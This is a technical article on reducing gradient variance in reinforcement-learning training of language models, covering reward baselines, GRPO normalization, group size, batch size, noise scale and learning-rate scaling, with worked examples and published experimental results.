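Subtracting the mean reward reduces variance only when the success probability $p$ is below $\tfrac23$. At $p=0.9$, it multiplies the variance by 64. Without a baseline, a success gives a gradient estimate of 0.1 and a failure gives 0, both close to the true gradient of 0.09. With a baseline of 0.9, a success gives 0.01 and a failure gives 0.81, so the 10% of responses that fail contribute 90% of the expected gradient. With a baseline of 0.1, both outcomes give exactly 0.09, so the variance is zero.

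Dayan found this optimum in 1990 for any choice between two actions. The formula, as Weaver and Tao report it, weights each action's reward by the probability of the *other* action, which here gives $1\cdot(1-p)+0\cdot p=1-p$.

The exact cancellation depends on there being only two outcomes. Because the scores average to zero, the two scores must point in opposite directions, however many parameters the model has, so a single baseline can make both estimates equal. With more outcomes, the scores generally don't lie along one line, and rescaling them can't make them the same vector. In the two-token toy model, all four scores have the same length, so the best baseline is the mean reward, $\tfrac14$, which lowers the variance from $\tfrac3{32}$ to $\tfrac1{16}$.

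The harm at high success rates is also likely to be much smaller in a language model than in this model. At $p=0.9$, the squared score of a failure here is 81 times that of a success, because failure is the one rare outcome. In a language model, any particular long response is rare, whether right or wrong, and its score is a sum over many tokens. Suppose instead that failures have only twice the average squared score length of successes, which we set to 1. The weighted average reward is then 0.82. The expected squared length of the estimate is 0.90 without a baseline, 0.171 with the mean reward and 0.164 with the optimum, so the mean achieves nearly all of the possible reduction.

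### Estimating the mean from a group

The expected reward for a prompt is unknown and has to be estimated. RLOO's baseline for response $i$ is the *leave-one-out mean* $\bar R_{-i}$, the average reward of the other $G-1$ responses in its group. Given the prompt, those responses are independent of response $i$, so the gradient estimate is unbiased.

GRPO subtracts the mean $\bar R$ of the whole group, which includes $R_i$ and so breaks the independence. The effect is simple, though. Since $\bar R=\tfrac1GR_i+\tfrac{G-1}{G}\bar R_{-i}$,

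$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(R_i-\bar R_{-i}\big).$$

Before any further normalization, GRPO's estimate is therefore $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out estimate, or three-quarters of it in groups of four. Its expectation, $\tfrac{G-1}{G}\nabla J$, has the same direction as the true gradient, and multiplying the learning rate by $G/(G-1)$ corrects the size. The ratio of variance to squared mean is the same for both estimates.

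Zhou and colleagues showed that the leave-one-out estimate belongs to a class that statisticians have studied since 1948. A *U-statistic* averages a symmetric function over all pairs (or larger subsets) in a sample. Here the average runs over pairs of responses to one prompt:

$$\hat g=\binom G2^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(S_i-S_j)(R_i-R_j).$$

Each pair moves the policy toward the better response and away from the worse one, and a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing.

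This form separates the noise into two uncorrelated parts. The first is the error that would remain if the trainer knew the exact mean reward. The second comes from estimating that mean. Zhou and colleagues prove that the second part shrinks as $1/G^2$, against $1/G$ for the first. Expanding the square gives the full expression for a fixed prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat g-\nabla J\rVert^2\big]=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{mean}}}{G}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lVert S\rVert^2]\operatorname{Var}(R)+\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2}{G(G-1)},$$

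where $\sigma^2_{\text{mean}}$ is the single-response variance with the exact mean as baseline. In the toy model:

| Group size $G$ | No baseline | Leave-one-out mean | Exact mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.0234 | 0.0260 | 0.0156 |
| 8 | 0.0117 | 0.0100 | 0.0078 |
| 16 | 0.0059 | 0.0044 | 0.0039 |
| 64 | 0.00146 | 0.00101 | 0.00098 |

In a group of two, the estimated baseline is noisy enough to double the variance. At $G=5$, it leaves the variance unchanged. More generally, if the length of the score vector is unrelated to reward and the gradient is small compared with the noise, the leave-one-out mean reduces variance when $p>1/G$, meaning the group contains more than one success on average, and adds noise on harder prompts.

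Zhou and colleagues measured the gradient error on 500 arithmetic questions for Qwen2.5-0.5B in its base version, its instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned version with worked examples in the prompt. They compared no baseline, the leave-one-out mean, and an "oracle" baseline (the true expected reward for each prompt) at group sizes $G$ of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Using no baseline gave the largest error for every model and group size, and the oracle gave the smallest. The leave-one-out error was already close to the oracle's at $G=8$ and nearly indistinguishable from it at 32 and 64. This matches the formula, in which the excess is roughly $1/(G-1)$ when the gradient is small, or 33% at $G=4$, 14% at $G=8$ and 2% at $G=64$.

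The oracle still uses the mean reward, so a baseline that matches the oracle can still differ from $b^*$. Larger groups also mean fewer prompts in a batch of fixed size, so the group size that gives the most accurate baseline may not give the most accurate gradient estimate.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

When groups are large, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes a prompt's objective from its success rate $p$ to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, a result that Zhou and colleagues credit to Davis and Recht. This new objective can increase even when average success falls. Suppose an update raises the success rate on one prompt from 1% to 2% and lowers it on another from 50% to 46%. Average success falls by 1.5 percentage points, but $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ rises by 0.083 on the first prompt and falls by only 0.080 on the second, so the normalized objective increases overall.

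In small groups the distortion is much weaker. If a fraction $k$ of the group succeeds, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(1-k)}$, and averaging over the possible values of $k$ shows that normalization multiplies the prompt's gradient by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{k(1-k)}\,\big]}{p(1-p)}\le\sqrt{G-1}.$$

| Group size | Multiplier at $p=0.5$ | Multiplier at $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
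| 16 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 10.1 |

With four responses per prompt, normalization gives hard and medium prompts nearly equal multipliers, so it acts much like a higher learning rate. With 16 responses, a prompt with a 1% success rate gets about twice the multiplier of one with a 50% success rate. Zeng and colleagues leave out the division in their main experiments, citing earlier work that found it biases the objective without improving performance.

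### A baseline for each token

A single baseline per response can't depend on what the model has already written. PPO instead trains a value function, or *critic*, to predict the reward from the prompt and the text so far. In the toy model, the expected reward is $\tfrac14$ before the first token, $\tfrac12$ after an *a* and 0 after a *b*. Using these values as baselines for the two tokens lowers the variance from $\tfrac1{16}$ to $\tfrac3{64}$.

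The exact critic's benefit over the mean-reward baseline grows if we append the ignored tokens from the earlier example to the end of each response. Each appended token adds $\tfrac3{64}$ to the variance with the mean reward as baseline but nothing with an exact critic, because the first two tokens determine the reward and $R-b$ is zero from then on.

A critic has to learn these values, and its errors add variance. Xu and Ding call critic training unstable. Ahmadian and colleagues found that simpler estimators can beat PPO, which suggests that the critic's theoretical advantage can disappear in practice. Even a perfect value function is not always the best choice. Greensmith and colleagues constructed cases in which replacing it with a different function removes all the variance without adding bias.

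The Optimal Token Baseline of Li and colleagues, presented at ICML 2026, varies by token without needing a critic. For each response in a group, they keep a running total $W_t$ of the squared score lengths of its tokens up to position $t$. The baseline at that position is the group's average reward weighted by these totals:

$$B_t=\frac{\sum_iR_i\,W_{t,i}}{\sum_iW_{t,i}}.$$

In place of the squared score lengths they use squared logit-gradient norms, which require no extra backpropagation.

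Li and colleagues derive this baseline by minimizing a surrogate, $\mathbb{E}[W_t(R-B_t)^2]$, at each position, so despite its name it does not minimize the gradient variance itself. When the reward comes at the end and the baseline depends only on the prompt and position, the exact optimum is $\mathbb{E}[R\,s_t^{\top}S]/\mathbb{E}[\lVert s_t\rVert^2]$, but computing it would require the inner products between full gradients of different tokens.

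Their derivation of the surrogate assumes that the scores of different tokens in a response tend to point in similar directions. But those scores are uncorrelated, so their inner products average exactly zero and can't all be positive. They also assume that the remaining energy is about the same for every response to a prompt, although in their own measurements the ranking of responses by energy changes repeatedly during generation.

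Li and colleagues prove that the Optimal Token Baseline beats any single baseline on the surrogate, but it can do worse on the variance. In the version of the toy model where both tokens share one parameter, every token has the same squared score length, so the Optimal Token Baseline is the mean reward, $\tfrac14$, and the variance is $\tfrac3{32}$. The best single baseline, $\tfrac12$, lowers the variance to $\tfrac1{16}$.

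Estimating the weighted average from a group also causes a bias that a different learning rate can't correct. The group average includes each response's own reward, which multiplies that response's update by $1-W_{t,i}/\sum_jW_{t,j}$. If $W_{t,i}$ is half of the group's total, the update is halved, but if it is a small share, the update barely shrinks. Li and colleagues regard this bias as negligible and note that it shrinks in proportion to $1/G$.

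The method nevertheless did well in their experiments. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with groups of 16 and reported each method's highest score during training:

| Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean (GRPO) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| Mean weighted by response length | 27.3 | 35.3 | 84.5 | 93.3 |
| Mean weighted by total energy | 30.1 | 33.1 | 80.6 | 90.8 |
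| Optimal Token Baseline | 30.3 | 37.3 | 85.1 | 93.4 |

Training with the Optimal Token Baseline also worked about as well with groups of 4 as with groups of 32. The smaller groups used 66% fewer tokens for ordinary reasoning and 68% fewer when the model could run Python code. Much of the method's advantage over the other methods appeared after their training had collapsed, so the scores in the table don't isolate the effect of variance on progress during stable training.

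Weighting by the running total also beat weighting by each token's own squared score length. Li and colleagues take this as support for their assumption about similar directions, but the running total could work for other reasons.

### Using other prompts and earlier steps

With only a few responses per prompt, the group mean is noisy. Zeng and colleagues reduce the noise by *shrinkage*, which pulls each prompt's estimate toward the average over the rest of the batch. Their baseline for response $i$ is

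$$b_i=(1-\lambda)\,\bar R_{-i}+\lambda\,\bar R_{\text{other prompts}}.$$

The best $\lambda$ depends on two quantities. One is the noise in the leave-one-out mean, $v=\mathbb{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)]/(G-1)$. The other is the variance $s$ of the true mean rewards across prompts. For a batch of $P$ prompts,

$$\lambda^*=\frac{P-1}{P}\cdot\frac{v}{v+s}.$$

Suppose the reward variance within a prompt averages 0.15 and $s=0.10$. With 64 prompts and 4 responses each, $v=0.05$ and the baseline puts 33% of its weight on the other prompts. With 16 responses each, $v=0.01$ and the weight drops to 9%. The baseline is a biased estimate of a prompt's mean reward, but the gradient estimate stays unbiased because the trainer computes every part of $b_i$, including $\lambda$, without using response $i$.

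In four training runs, Zeng and colleagues measured gradient variances 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% lower than with the leave-one-out mean. The largest reduction is probably not due to the baseline alone. If score length is unrelated to reward and the gradient is small, even knowing each prompt's mean reward exactly would remove only about $1/G$ of the variance, which is at most half. Each method trained its own model, and the variance also depends on the model's current policy.

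The gains in accuracy were modest. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with five random seeds. The shrinkage baseline reached 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% accuracy with 2, 4 and 8 responses per prompt. The best of the five other baselines in each case reached 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3%.

Xu and Ding's method samples one response per prompt instead of a group, and keeps a running estimate of each prompt's success probability between visits. After each visit, the estimate moves toward the new result, and old results lose weight faster when the policy has changed more. The trainer subtracts the estimate made before the current response from that response's reward, so the estimate is independent of the response. The starting estimates come from eight responses per prompt, sampled from the initial model.

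This baseline cut the variance of the reward term $R-b$ by nearly half, though the variance of the gradient also depends on the score. Without the baseline, performance on AIME 2025 dropped sharply. With Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks, the method averaged 63.8 for majority votes over 32 responses, compared with 60.4 for GRPO, but the average accuracy of single responses was only slightly higher, at 56.0 compared with 55.7. The method also samples prompts of medium difficulty more often and normalizes rewards across the whole batch, so the comparison with GRPO does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

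Xu and Ding's main objection to groups is that all the responses in a group often earn the same reward, which makes the group's gradient estimate zero. In their GRPO run, the share of samples in such groups rose from about 60% to over 80%, which they describe as wasted computation. However, those zeros are a legitimate part of an unbiased estimate, and on a prompt that the model can never solve, zero is the correct gradient. On such a prompt, a running estimate of the expected reward that was slightly above zero would give every failed response a small negative weight, which would only add noise. Uniform groups are most wasteful on prompts that the model solves occasionally, where a trainer may generate many groups before one contains a success.

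### Why the exponent stays at four

The convergence guarantee holds for all the unbiased baselines. When each response's baseline is computed from the other responses in its group, the gradient terms within the group are no longer independent. Groups for different prompts are still independent, so the proof holds if it uses the variance of one group's estimate divided by the number of prompts. A baseline computed from earlier training steps is also acceptable, because Ghadimi and Lan require only that the noise have mean zero given the past.

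In the guarantee, a baseline changes only the factor $\sigma^2$ in $8\Delta L\sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$. In the earlier example, a baseline that removes three-quarters of the variance cuts the requirement from 80 million responses to 20 million. Halving $\varepsilon$ would still multiply that number by 16, to 320 million.

The exponent would fall only if the variance shrank along with the gradient. If $\sigma^2$ were at most $k\varepsilon^2$ for some constant $k$ throughout training, the count would become $8\Delta Lk/\varepsilon^2$. In the two-outcome model, the baseline $1-p$ removes the noise entirely. For a language model, the variance at a point with zero gradient is $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2\lVert S\rVert^2]$. This is zero only if every response with a nonzero score earns exactly the baseline reward for its prompt. Some noise therefore remains if the model solves a prompt only some of the time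 and both correct and incorrect responses have nonzero scores.

Zhou and colleagues find the same pattern under a stronger assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which says that the squared gradient is at least a constant times the policy's shortfall from the best achievable reward. With a step size that shrinks as $1/n$, their bound on the expected shortfall after $n$ updates also shrinks as $1/n$, and the estimator's mean squared error affects only the constant factor. With a constant step size, that error sets the noise floor. In both cases a better baseline improves the bound by a constant factor, as averaging more responses does.

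## Batch size: less noise for more samples

A baseline lowers the variance of each response's gradient estimate. Averaging over more responses lowers the variance of the update, whatever the baseline, but the model has to generate them all.

Let $e_i=g_i-\nabla J$ be the error of response $i$'s estimate. For $B$ independent responses,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big\lVert\frac1B\sum_i e_i\Big\rVert^2\Big]=\frac1{B^2}\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert e_i\rVert^2\big]+\frac1{B^2}\sum_{i\ne j}\mathbb{E}\big[e_i^{\top}e_j\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{B}.$$

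The products of different errors average to zero because the errors are independent and have mean zero. That leaves $B$ terms of size $\sigma^2$, divided by $B^2$, so the mean squared error is $\sigma^2/B$. The typical error is the square root of this, so it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt B$.

### How large a batch the guarantee can use

The convergence guarantee limits the mean squared gradient to $2\Delta/(\eta T)+\eta L\sigma^2/B$. If a trainer doubles both the batch and the learning rate, the second term (the noise floor) stays the same. Each update then moves twice as far, so half as many are enough, and the total number of responses does not change. The exchange works until $\eta$ reaches $1/L$, the largest learning rate that the proof allows, which happens at $B=2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$. For the earlier example, with $\Delta=1$, $L=10$, $\sigma^2=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is a batch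 of 20,000:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Updates | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 80,000 | 80 million |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 8,000 | 80 million |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 80 million |
| 40,000 | 0.1 | 2,667 | 107 million |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 2,222 | 222 million |

Batches larger than 20,000 responses still lower the noise floor, but even exact gradients would need 2,000 updates. Increasing the batch from 20,000 to 100,000 responses uses five times as many responses per update but reduces the number of updates by less than half, so most of the extra responses are wasted.

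The total number of responses stays flat in part of the table only because the learning rate rises with the batch size. If the trainer doubles the batch from 1,000 to 2,000 but leaves $\eta$ at 0.005, the guarantee takes 53,333 updates instead of the 40,000 it takes with the higher rate, and the total rises from 80 million to 107 million responses.

### The gradient noise scale

The sharp corner at 20,000 comes from a shortcut in the proof, which replaced the factor $1-L\eta/2$ by its smallest value, $\tfrac12$. If we keep the factor and choose the best learning rate for each batch size, the number of updates becomes

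$$T=\frac{2\Delta L}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2}{B}\Big).$$

In the example this is $2{,}000\,(1+10{,}000/B)$ updates, which use $2{,}000\,(B+10{,}000)$ responses. That is 22 million responses for batches of 1,000, 40 million for batches of 10,000 and 220 million for batches of 100,000. The number of responses now rises smoothly with batch size, and a batch of 10,000 needs twice the minimum number of responses and twice the minimum number of updates.

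That turning point, $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, is the *gradient noise scale* at a $\theta$ where the true gradient has norm $\varepsilon$. At any other $\theta$ it is

$$B_{\text{noise}}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2},$$

the batch size at which the noise in the averaged gradient is as large, in mean square, as the gradient itself. The ratios of variance to squared gradient in the earlier tables are therefore noise scales. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a noise scale of at least 99 on that problem if it trains without a baseline.

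McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed using the noise scale to predict the *critical batch size*, beyond which larger batches need clearly more samples for the same progress. Their model for the number of updates has the same form as the formula above, with the critical batch size in place of $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$. In carefully tuned training runs on many tasks, the critical batch size ranged from 20, for a small image autoencoder, to more than 10 million, and the noise scale predicted it to within about a factor of 10.

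The prediction rests on two assumptions that Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, consider doubtful for language models: that the optimizer is plain SGD, and that the objective curves equally in every direction. Without equal curvature, the relevant quantity is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{\nabla J^{\top}H\,\nabla J},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a single estimate and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Noise in flat directions drops out of this version. In the toy model with ten ignored tokens, the simple noise scale is 23, but the curvature-weighted one is still 3.

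Merrill and colleagues also measured the critical batch size directly during the pre-training of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. At each of several checkpoints, they trained copies of the model for 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not raise the loss. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at about 4,096 documents. The simple noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. So although a noise scale measured during language-model training is good evidence of how noisy the gradient is, it does not reliably indicate which batch size to use.

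The critical batch size also changes during training. In the two-outcome model with the mean reward as baseline, it falls from 97 at a 1% success rate to zero at 50%, then rises back to 97 at 99%. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, Park (2026) found that it rose as the policy stabilized on ten Atari games, though with a method that learns action values instead of a policy gradient. Merrill and colleagues used its growth in pre-training by starting the 1B model with small batches and doubling the batch size as training went on. They reached a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer updates.

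### Prompts and responses per prompt

The $1/B$ law needs independent responses, and responses to the same prompt share that prompt's deviation from the average gradient. Suppose a batch has $P$ prompts with $G$ responses each, so that $B=PG$. Two constants describe the noise. The first, $c_1$, is the expected squared distance between one prompt's gradient and $\nabla J$. The second, $c_2$, is the variance of a single response's estimate around its own prompt's gradient, averaged over prompts. Averaging $G$ responses divides $c_2$ by $G$ but leaves $c_1$ alone, and averaging over $P$ prompts then divides both by $P$:

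$$\frac{c_1}{P}+\frac{c_2}{PG}.$$

In the earlier example with two equally common prompts, $c_1=\tfrac1{32}$ and $c_2=\tfrac1{16}$. Eight responses to eight independently drawn prompts give a variance of 0.012, and eight responses to one prompt give 0.039.

A third term appears when the group also supplies the baseline. For a fixed prompt, the noise in the leave-one-out mean added $\big(\mathbb{E}[\lVert S\rVert^2]\operatorname{Var}(R)+\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2\big)/(G(G-1))$ to the error. With $c_3$ as the average of that numerator over prompts, and $G(G-1)$ rounded to $G^2$, the error of the batch gradient is the expression that Zhou and colleagues derive:

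$$\frac{c_1}{P}+\frac{c_2}{PG}+\frac{c_3}{PG^2}=\frac1B\Big(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G}\Big).$$

For a fixed number of responses, larger groups mean fewer prompts and so more prompt noise, while smaller groups mean a noisier baseline. Setting the derivative with respect to $G$ to zero gives the best group size,

$$G^*=\sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

Neither the batch size nor the number of updates appears in it, so a trainer who doubles the budget should double the number of prompts and leave the groups as they are. With $c_1=1$ and $c_3=1024$, the best group size is 32. If $c_2$ is also 1024, the error depends on $G$ as follows:

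| Group size | Prompt noise $c_1G$ | Response noise $c_2$ | Baseline noise $c_3/G$ | Total, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1024 | 256 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 8 | 1024 | 128 | 1.07 |
| 16 | 16 | 1024 | 64 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 32 | 1024 | 32 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 64 | 1024 | 16 | 1.01 |
| 128 | 128 | 1024 | 8 | 1.07 |

The choice matters little here because most of the error is response noise, which depends only on the total number of responses. Equal values for $c_2$ and $c_3$ are realistic because, if the squared score length is unrelated to the reward, they differ only by terms the size of a squared gradient.

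In November 2026, Gong, Ye and colleagues, in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, estimated these constants from very large samples, up to 3,200 responses to each of 3,200 prompts. They also kept the exact $G(G-1)$, which raises the best group size by one, to $1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. The ratio $c_3/c_2$ was between 0.91 and 1.01 on all five tasks, but $c_3/c_1$ varied widely. The last three columns of the table follow from their ratios:

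| Task | $c_3/c_1$ | Best group size | Extra error at $G=8$ | Extra error at $G=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 4 | 19% | 188% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6 | 1% | 54% |
| Prime factorization | 41 | 7 | under 1% | 33% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 291 | 18 | 4% | 2% |
| DAPO-Math-17k (competition mathematics) | 507 | 24 | 6% | under 1% |

Groups of 8 and 32 are almost equally good on the two mathematics datasets, where response noise dominates, but large groups are inefficient on the synthetic tasks. Gong and colleagues made these estimates at a single point in training, using only the parameters of the last four layers.

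A trainer can't easily estimate $c_1$ from an ordinary batch. The variation among prompts' average gradients overestimates it, because each average comes from few responses and is itself noisy. By Gong and colleagues' formula for this bias, with eight responses per prompt the estimate on DAPO-Math-17k would be about 78 times too high on average, and the recommended group size would be about 4 instead of 24. Subtracting the bias can leave a negative estimate, so Gong and colleagues choose the group size that minimizes an upper confidence limit on the error, and re-estimate it about every 50 updates. In their experiments, models trained this way outperformed models trained with fixed group sizes.

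### Evidence on the best group size

Zhou and colleagues tested the formula by training models with different group sizes but the same number of responses per update. On GSM8K, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 1,024 responses per update and groups of 4 to 128, running each group size five times. Groups of 32 had the highest mean accuracy at four of the five checkpoints, though groups of 16 nearly matched them at two of those four. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

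On MATH, a set of competition problems, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once per setting:

| Responses per update | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=32$ | $G=64$ | $G=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| 2,048 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| 4,096 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.6 |

The best group size was 64 for the two smaller budgets and 128 for the largest. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shift happened because the supply of prompts was limited, which the theory doesn't account for, but it could also be chance. In the first row, accuracy falls, rises, falls and rises again as the groups grow, but under the formula it can change direction only once. Variation between runs is probably as large as the effect they were looking for.

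Neither experiment contradicts the formula or could confirm it. With the ratios Gong and colleagues measured on GSM8K, groups of 16 and 32 differ in gradient error by less than 2%, which is too small to show up in accuracy over five training runs.

### When one response per prompt is best

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed number of responses, the variance is lowest with one response per prompt. This seems to conflict with a best group size of 20 or 30, but the theorem takes the baseline as given. The trainer then doesn't need a group to estimate it, so the $c_3$ term disappears and the error is $(c_1G+c_2)/B$, which only grows with $G$. The result holds for the whole covariance matrix, so larger groups don't reduce the noise in any direction.

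They checked the result on a 7B OLMo model by comparing one response to each of $B$ prompts with eight responses to each of $B/8$ prompts. Both versions used baselines computed beforehand from eight separate responses per prompt. The version with eight responses per prompt consistently had higher variance, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains instead of mathematics alone. This matches the formula, since prompts from different domains should have more varied gradients and hence a larger $c_1$.

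The two results thus measure different things, because they differ in whether the responses used for the baseline count toward $B$. The eight extra responses per prompt did not count in that comparison. If a perfect baseline required no extra responses, the measured ratios imply that one response per prompt would have 8% less error than the best group size on DAPO-Math-17k and 39% less on base conversion.

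Choi and colleagues try to obtain the baseline with almost no extra computation by using a linear regression to predict each prompt's expected reward from the model's internal activations. Their method still samples two responses per prompt. The prediction uses activations from a generated response, so the method computes each response's baseline from the other response's activations to keep the gradient estimate unbiased.

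### Square-root learning-rate scaling

For plain SGD, the guarantee recommends a learning rate proportional to the batch size. AdamW, however, divides each coordinate of the gradient by its recent typical size, $\sqrt v$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt B$ when noise dominates. Treating all coordinates alike, the average step is then about

$$\eta\,\frac{\sqrt B}{\sigma}\,\nabla J.$$

AdamW therefore takes longer steps in the useful direction when the batch grows, even at a fixed learning rate. Doubling the batch lengthens the average step by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and raising the learning rate by the same factor makes it twice as long. Half as many updates then cover the same distance. This is the *square-root rule*, $\eta\propto\sqrt B$. It fails as the batch approaches the noise scale, because $\sqrt v$ stops shrinking once the true gradient makes up much of it. At a batch equal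 to the noise scale, the average movement per sample is about 29% lower than the rule implies.

In August 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent tested the rule with GRPO in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on 4,853 competition mathematics problems, after removing those the model always or never solved. Every run used eight responses per prompt and one update per batch. Batches ranged from 64 to 4,096 prompts (512 to 32,768 responses). The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ at 128 prompts and followed the square-root rule at other batch sizes. They measured average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 and compared the runs after equal numbers of training responses rather than updates.

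From 64 to 1,024 prompts, the learning curves stayed close together, mostly within a band of one percentage point on either side of their mean. The runs with 2,048 and 4,096 prompts departed from the band. The table shows what each run needed to reach about 77% accuracy:

| Prompts per update | Updates | Training responses | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
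| 256 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |
| 256, learning rate left at $10^{-6}$ | 100 | 204,800 | 16.9 |

The last row is a control run in which the batch doubled from 128 to 256 prompts but the learning rate stayed the same. It needed 67% more responses and 42% more time than the run with 128 prompts. The convergence guarantee predicted that doubling the batch alone would also increase the number of responses needed, but only by a third.

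Larger batches save time because they let the hardware generate responses faster, not because they reduce gradient noise. The runs with batches of 128 to 1,024 prompts all used the same total number of responses, but the one with the largest batch finished 29% sooner on the same hardware. To generate one token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can use a single reading for many responses at once. The time spent computing gradients rises nearly in proportion to the batch size, so larger batches save almost no time there.

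These counts are coarse because they depend on when the team evaluated each model. The 2,048-prompt run was at 79.6% at its recorded update and the 256-prompt run was at only 76.7%, so the 60% penalty for the 2,048-prompt run may be too high.

### What the length of the gradient reveals

Li, Wang and colleagues also recorded the length of the batch gradient, which contains information about the noise scale. Its mean square is

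$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat g\rVert^2\big]=\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2\Big(1+\frac{B_{\text{noise}}}{B}\Big).$$

If noise dominates the gradient estimate, the estimate's length falls with batch size $B$ as $B^{-1/2}$, which gives a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. If the true gradient dominates, the length does not depend on $B$. From 64 to 1,024 prompts, the median length fell with a slope of −0.468, close to the slope for pure noise. From 2,048 to 4,096 prompts, it fell to 0.823 times its previous value, whereas pure noise would give 0.707.

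The factor of 0.823 between batches of 16,384 and 32,768 responses fits the formula if the noise scale $B_{\text{noise}}$ is roughly 30,000 responses. This estimate assumes that the different runs had similar policies at the time, which is only approximately true. With the same noise scale, the formula predicts a slope of −0.46 over the smaller batches, nearly the value the team measured. The estimate also explains why the curves separated where they did. If the critical batch size were 30,000, batches of 16,384 would need about 50% more responses than batches of 1,024, and the table shows 60% more.

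The team also compared groups of 8 responses per prompt with groups of 16 at the same total, once with 1,024 responses per update and once with 2,048. The learning curves and gradient lengths were similar, so for these group sizes the relevant batch size is the number of responses, not the number of prompts. Gong and colleagues' constants for DAPO-Math-17k, the source of Tencent's math problems, imply a difference of only 5% in gradient error between the two group sizes.

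### Progress per sample in "Two Clocks"

Results from Li, Quan and colleagues in *Two Clocks* (October 2026) made the square-root rule look less reliable. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on DAPO-Math-17k. In their main experiments, they generated batches of 512, 1,536, 4,096 or 8,192 responses, split each batch into eighths, and updated the model once on each eighth. This is closer to common practice than Tencent's single update. Each group had eight responses, and the learning rate followed the square-root rule from three different starting values.

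Larger batches learned more slowly per sample, and the penalty grew with the learning rate:

| Learning rate at 512 responses | Samples to 15% accuracy, batch of 4,096 relative to 512 | Exponent | Critical batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 1.40 | 0.15 | 9,300 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 1.72 | 0.28 | 4,000 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 2.34 | 0.44 | 1,900 |

The exponent measures how the number of samples needed grows with batch size. It would be 0 if batch size made no difference and 1 if doubling the batch doubled the samples needed. Li, Quan and colleagues estimated it from several accuracy targets, then computed the critical batch size, at which training needs twice the minimum number of samples. Even at the middle learning rate, going from 512 to 1,536 responses required few extra samples. Some of the small-batch runs collapsed later, so small batches did not always end up ahead.

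Their explanation starts from the average movement that the square-root rule preserves. Let $b$ be the number of responses in one update and write the rule as $\eta=\kappa\sqrt b$. On an objective with downward curvature $H$ (here minus the matrix of second derivatives), the expected gain in reward per response is

$$\frac{\kappa\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2}{\sigma}-\frac{\kappa^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big(\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)+b\,\nabla J^{\top}H\,\nabla J\Big).$$

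Only the last term depends on the batch. The loss from curvature grows with the square of a step's length. If eight short steps lose 1 unit each, they lose 8 in total, while one step eight times as long covers the same distance but loses 64. The short steps lose less because each starts from a new estimate of the gradient. A higher learning rate lengthens all the steps, so the loss from curvature becomes important at a smaller batch.

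This explains the direction of the effect but not its size. In the formula, the critical batch is a multiple of $1/\kappa$ minus a positive constant, so a learning rate ten times higher should shrink it at least tenfold, but the measured values shrank about fivefold. Some of the gap may be measurement error, because the team evaluated the models only once every 8,192 responses and had at most two runs per setting.

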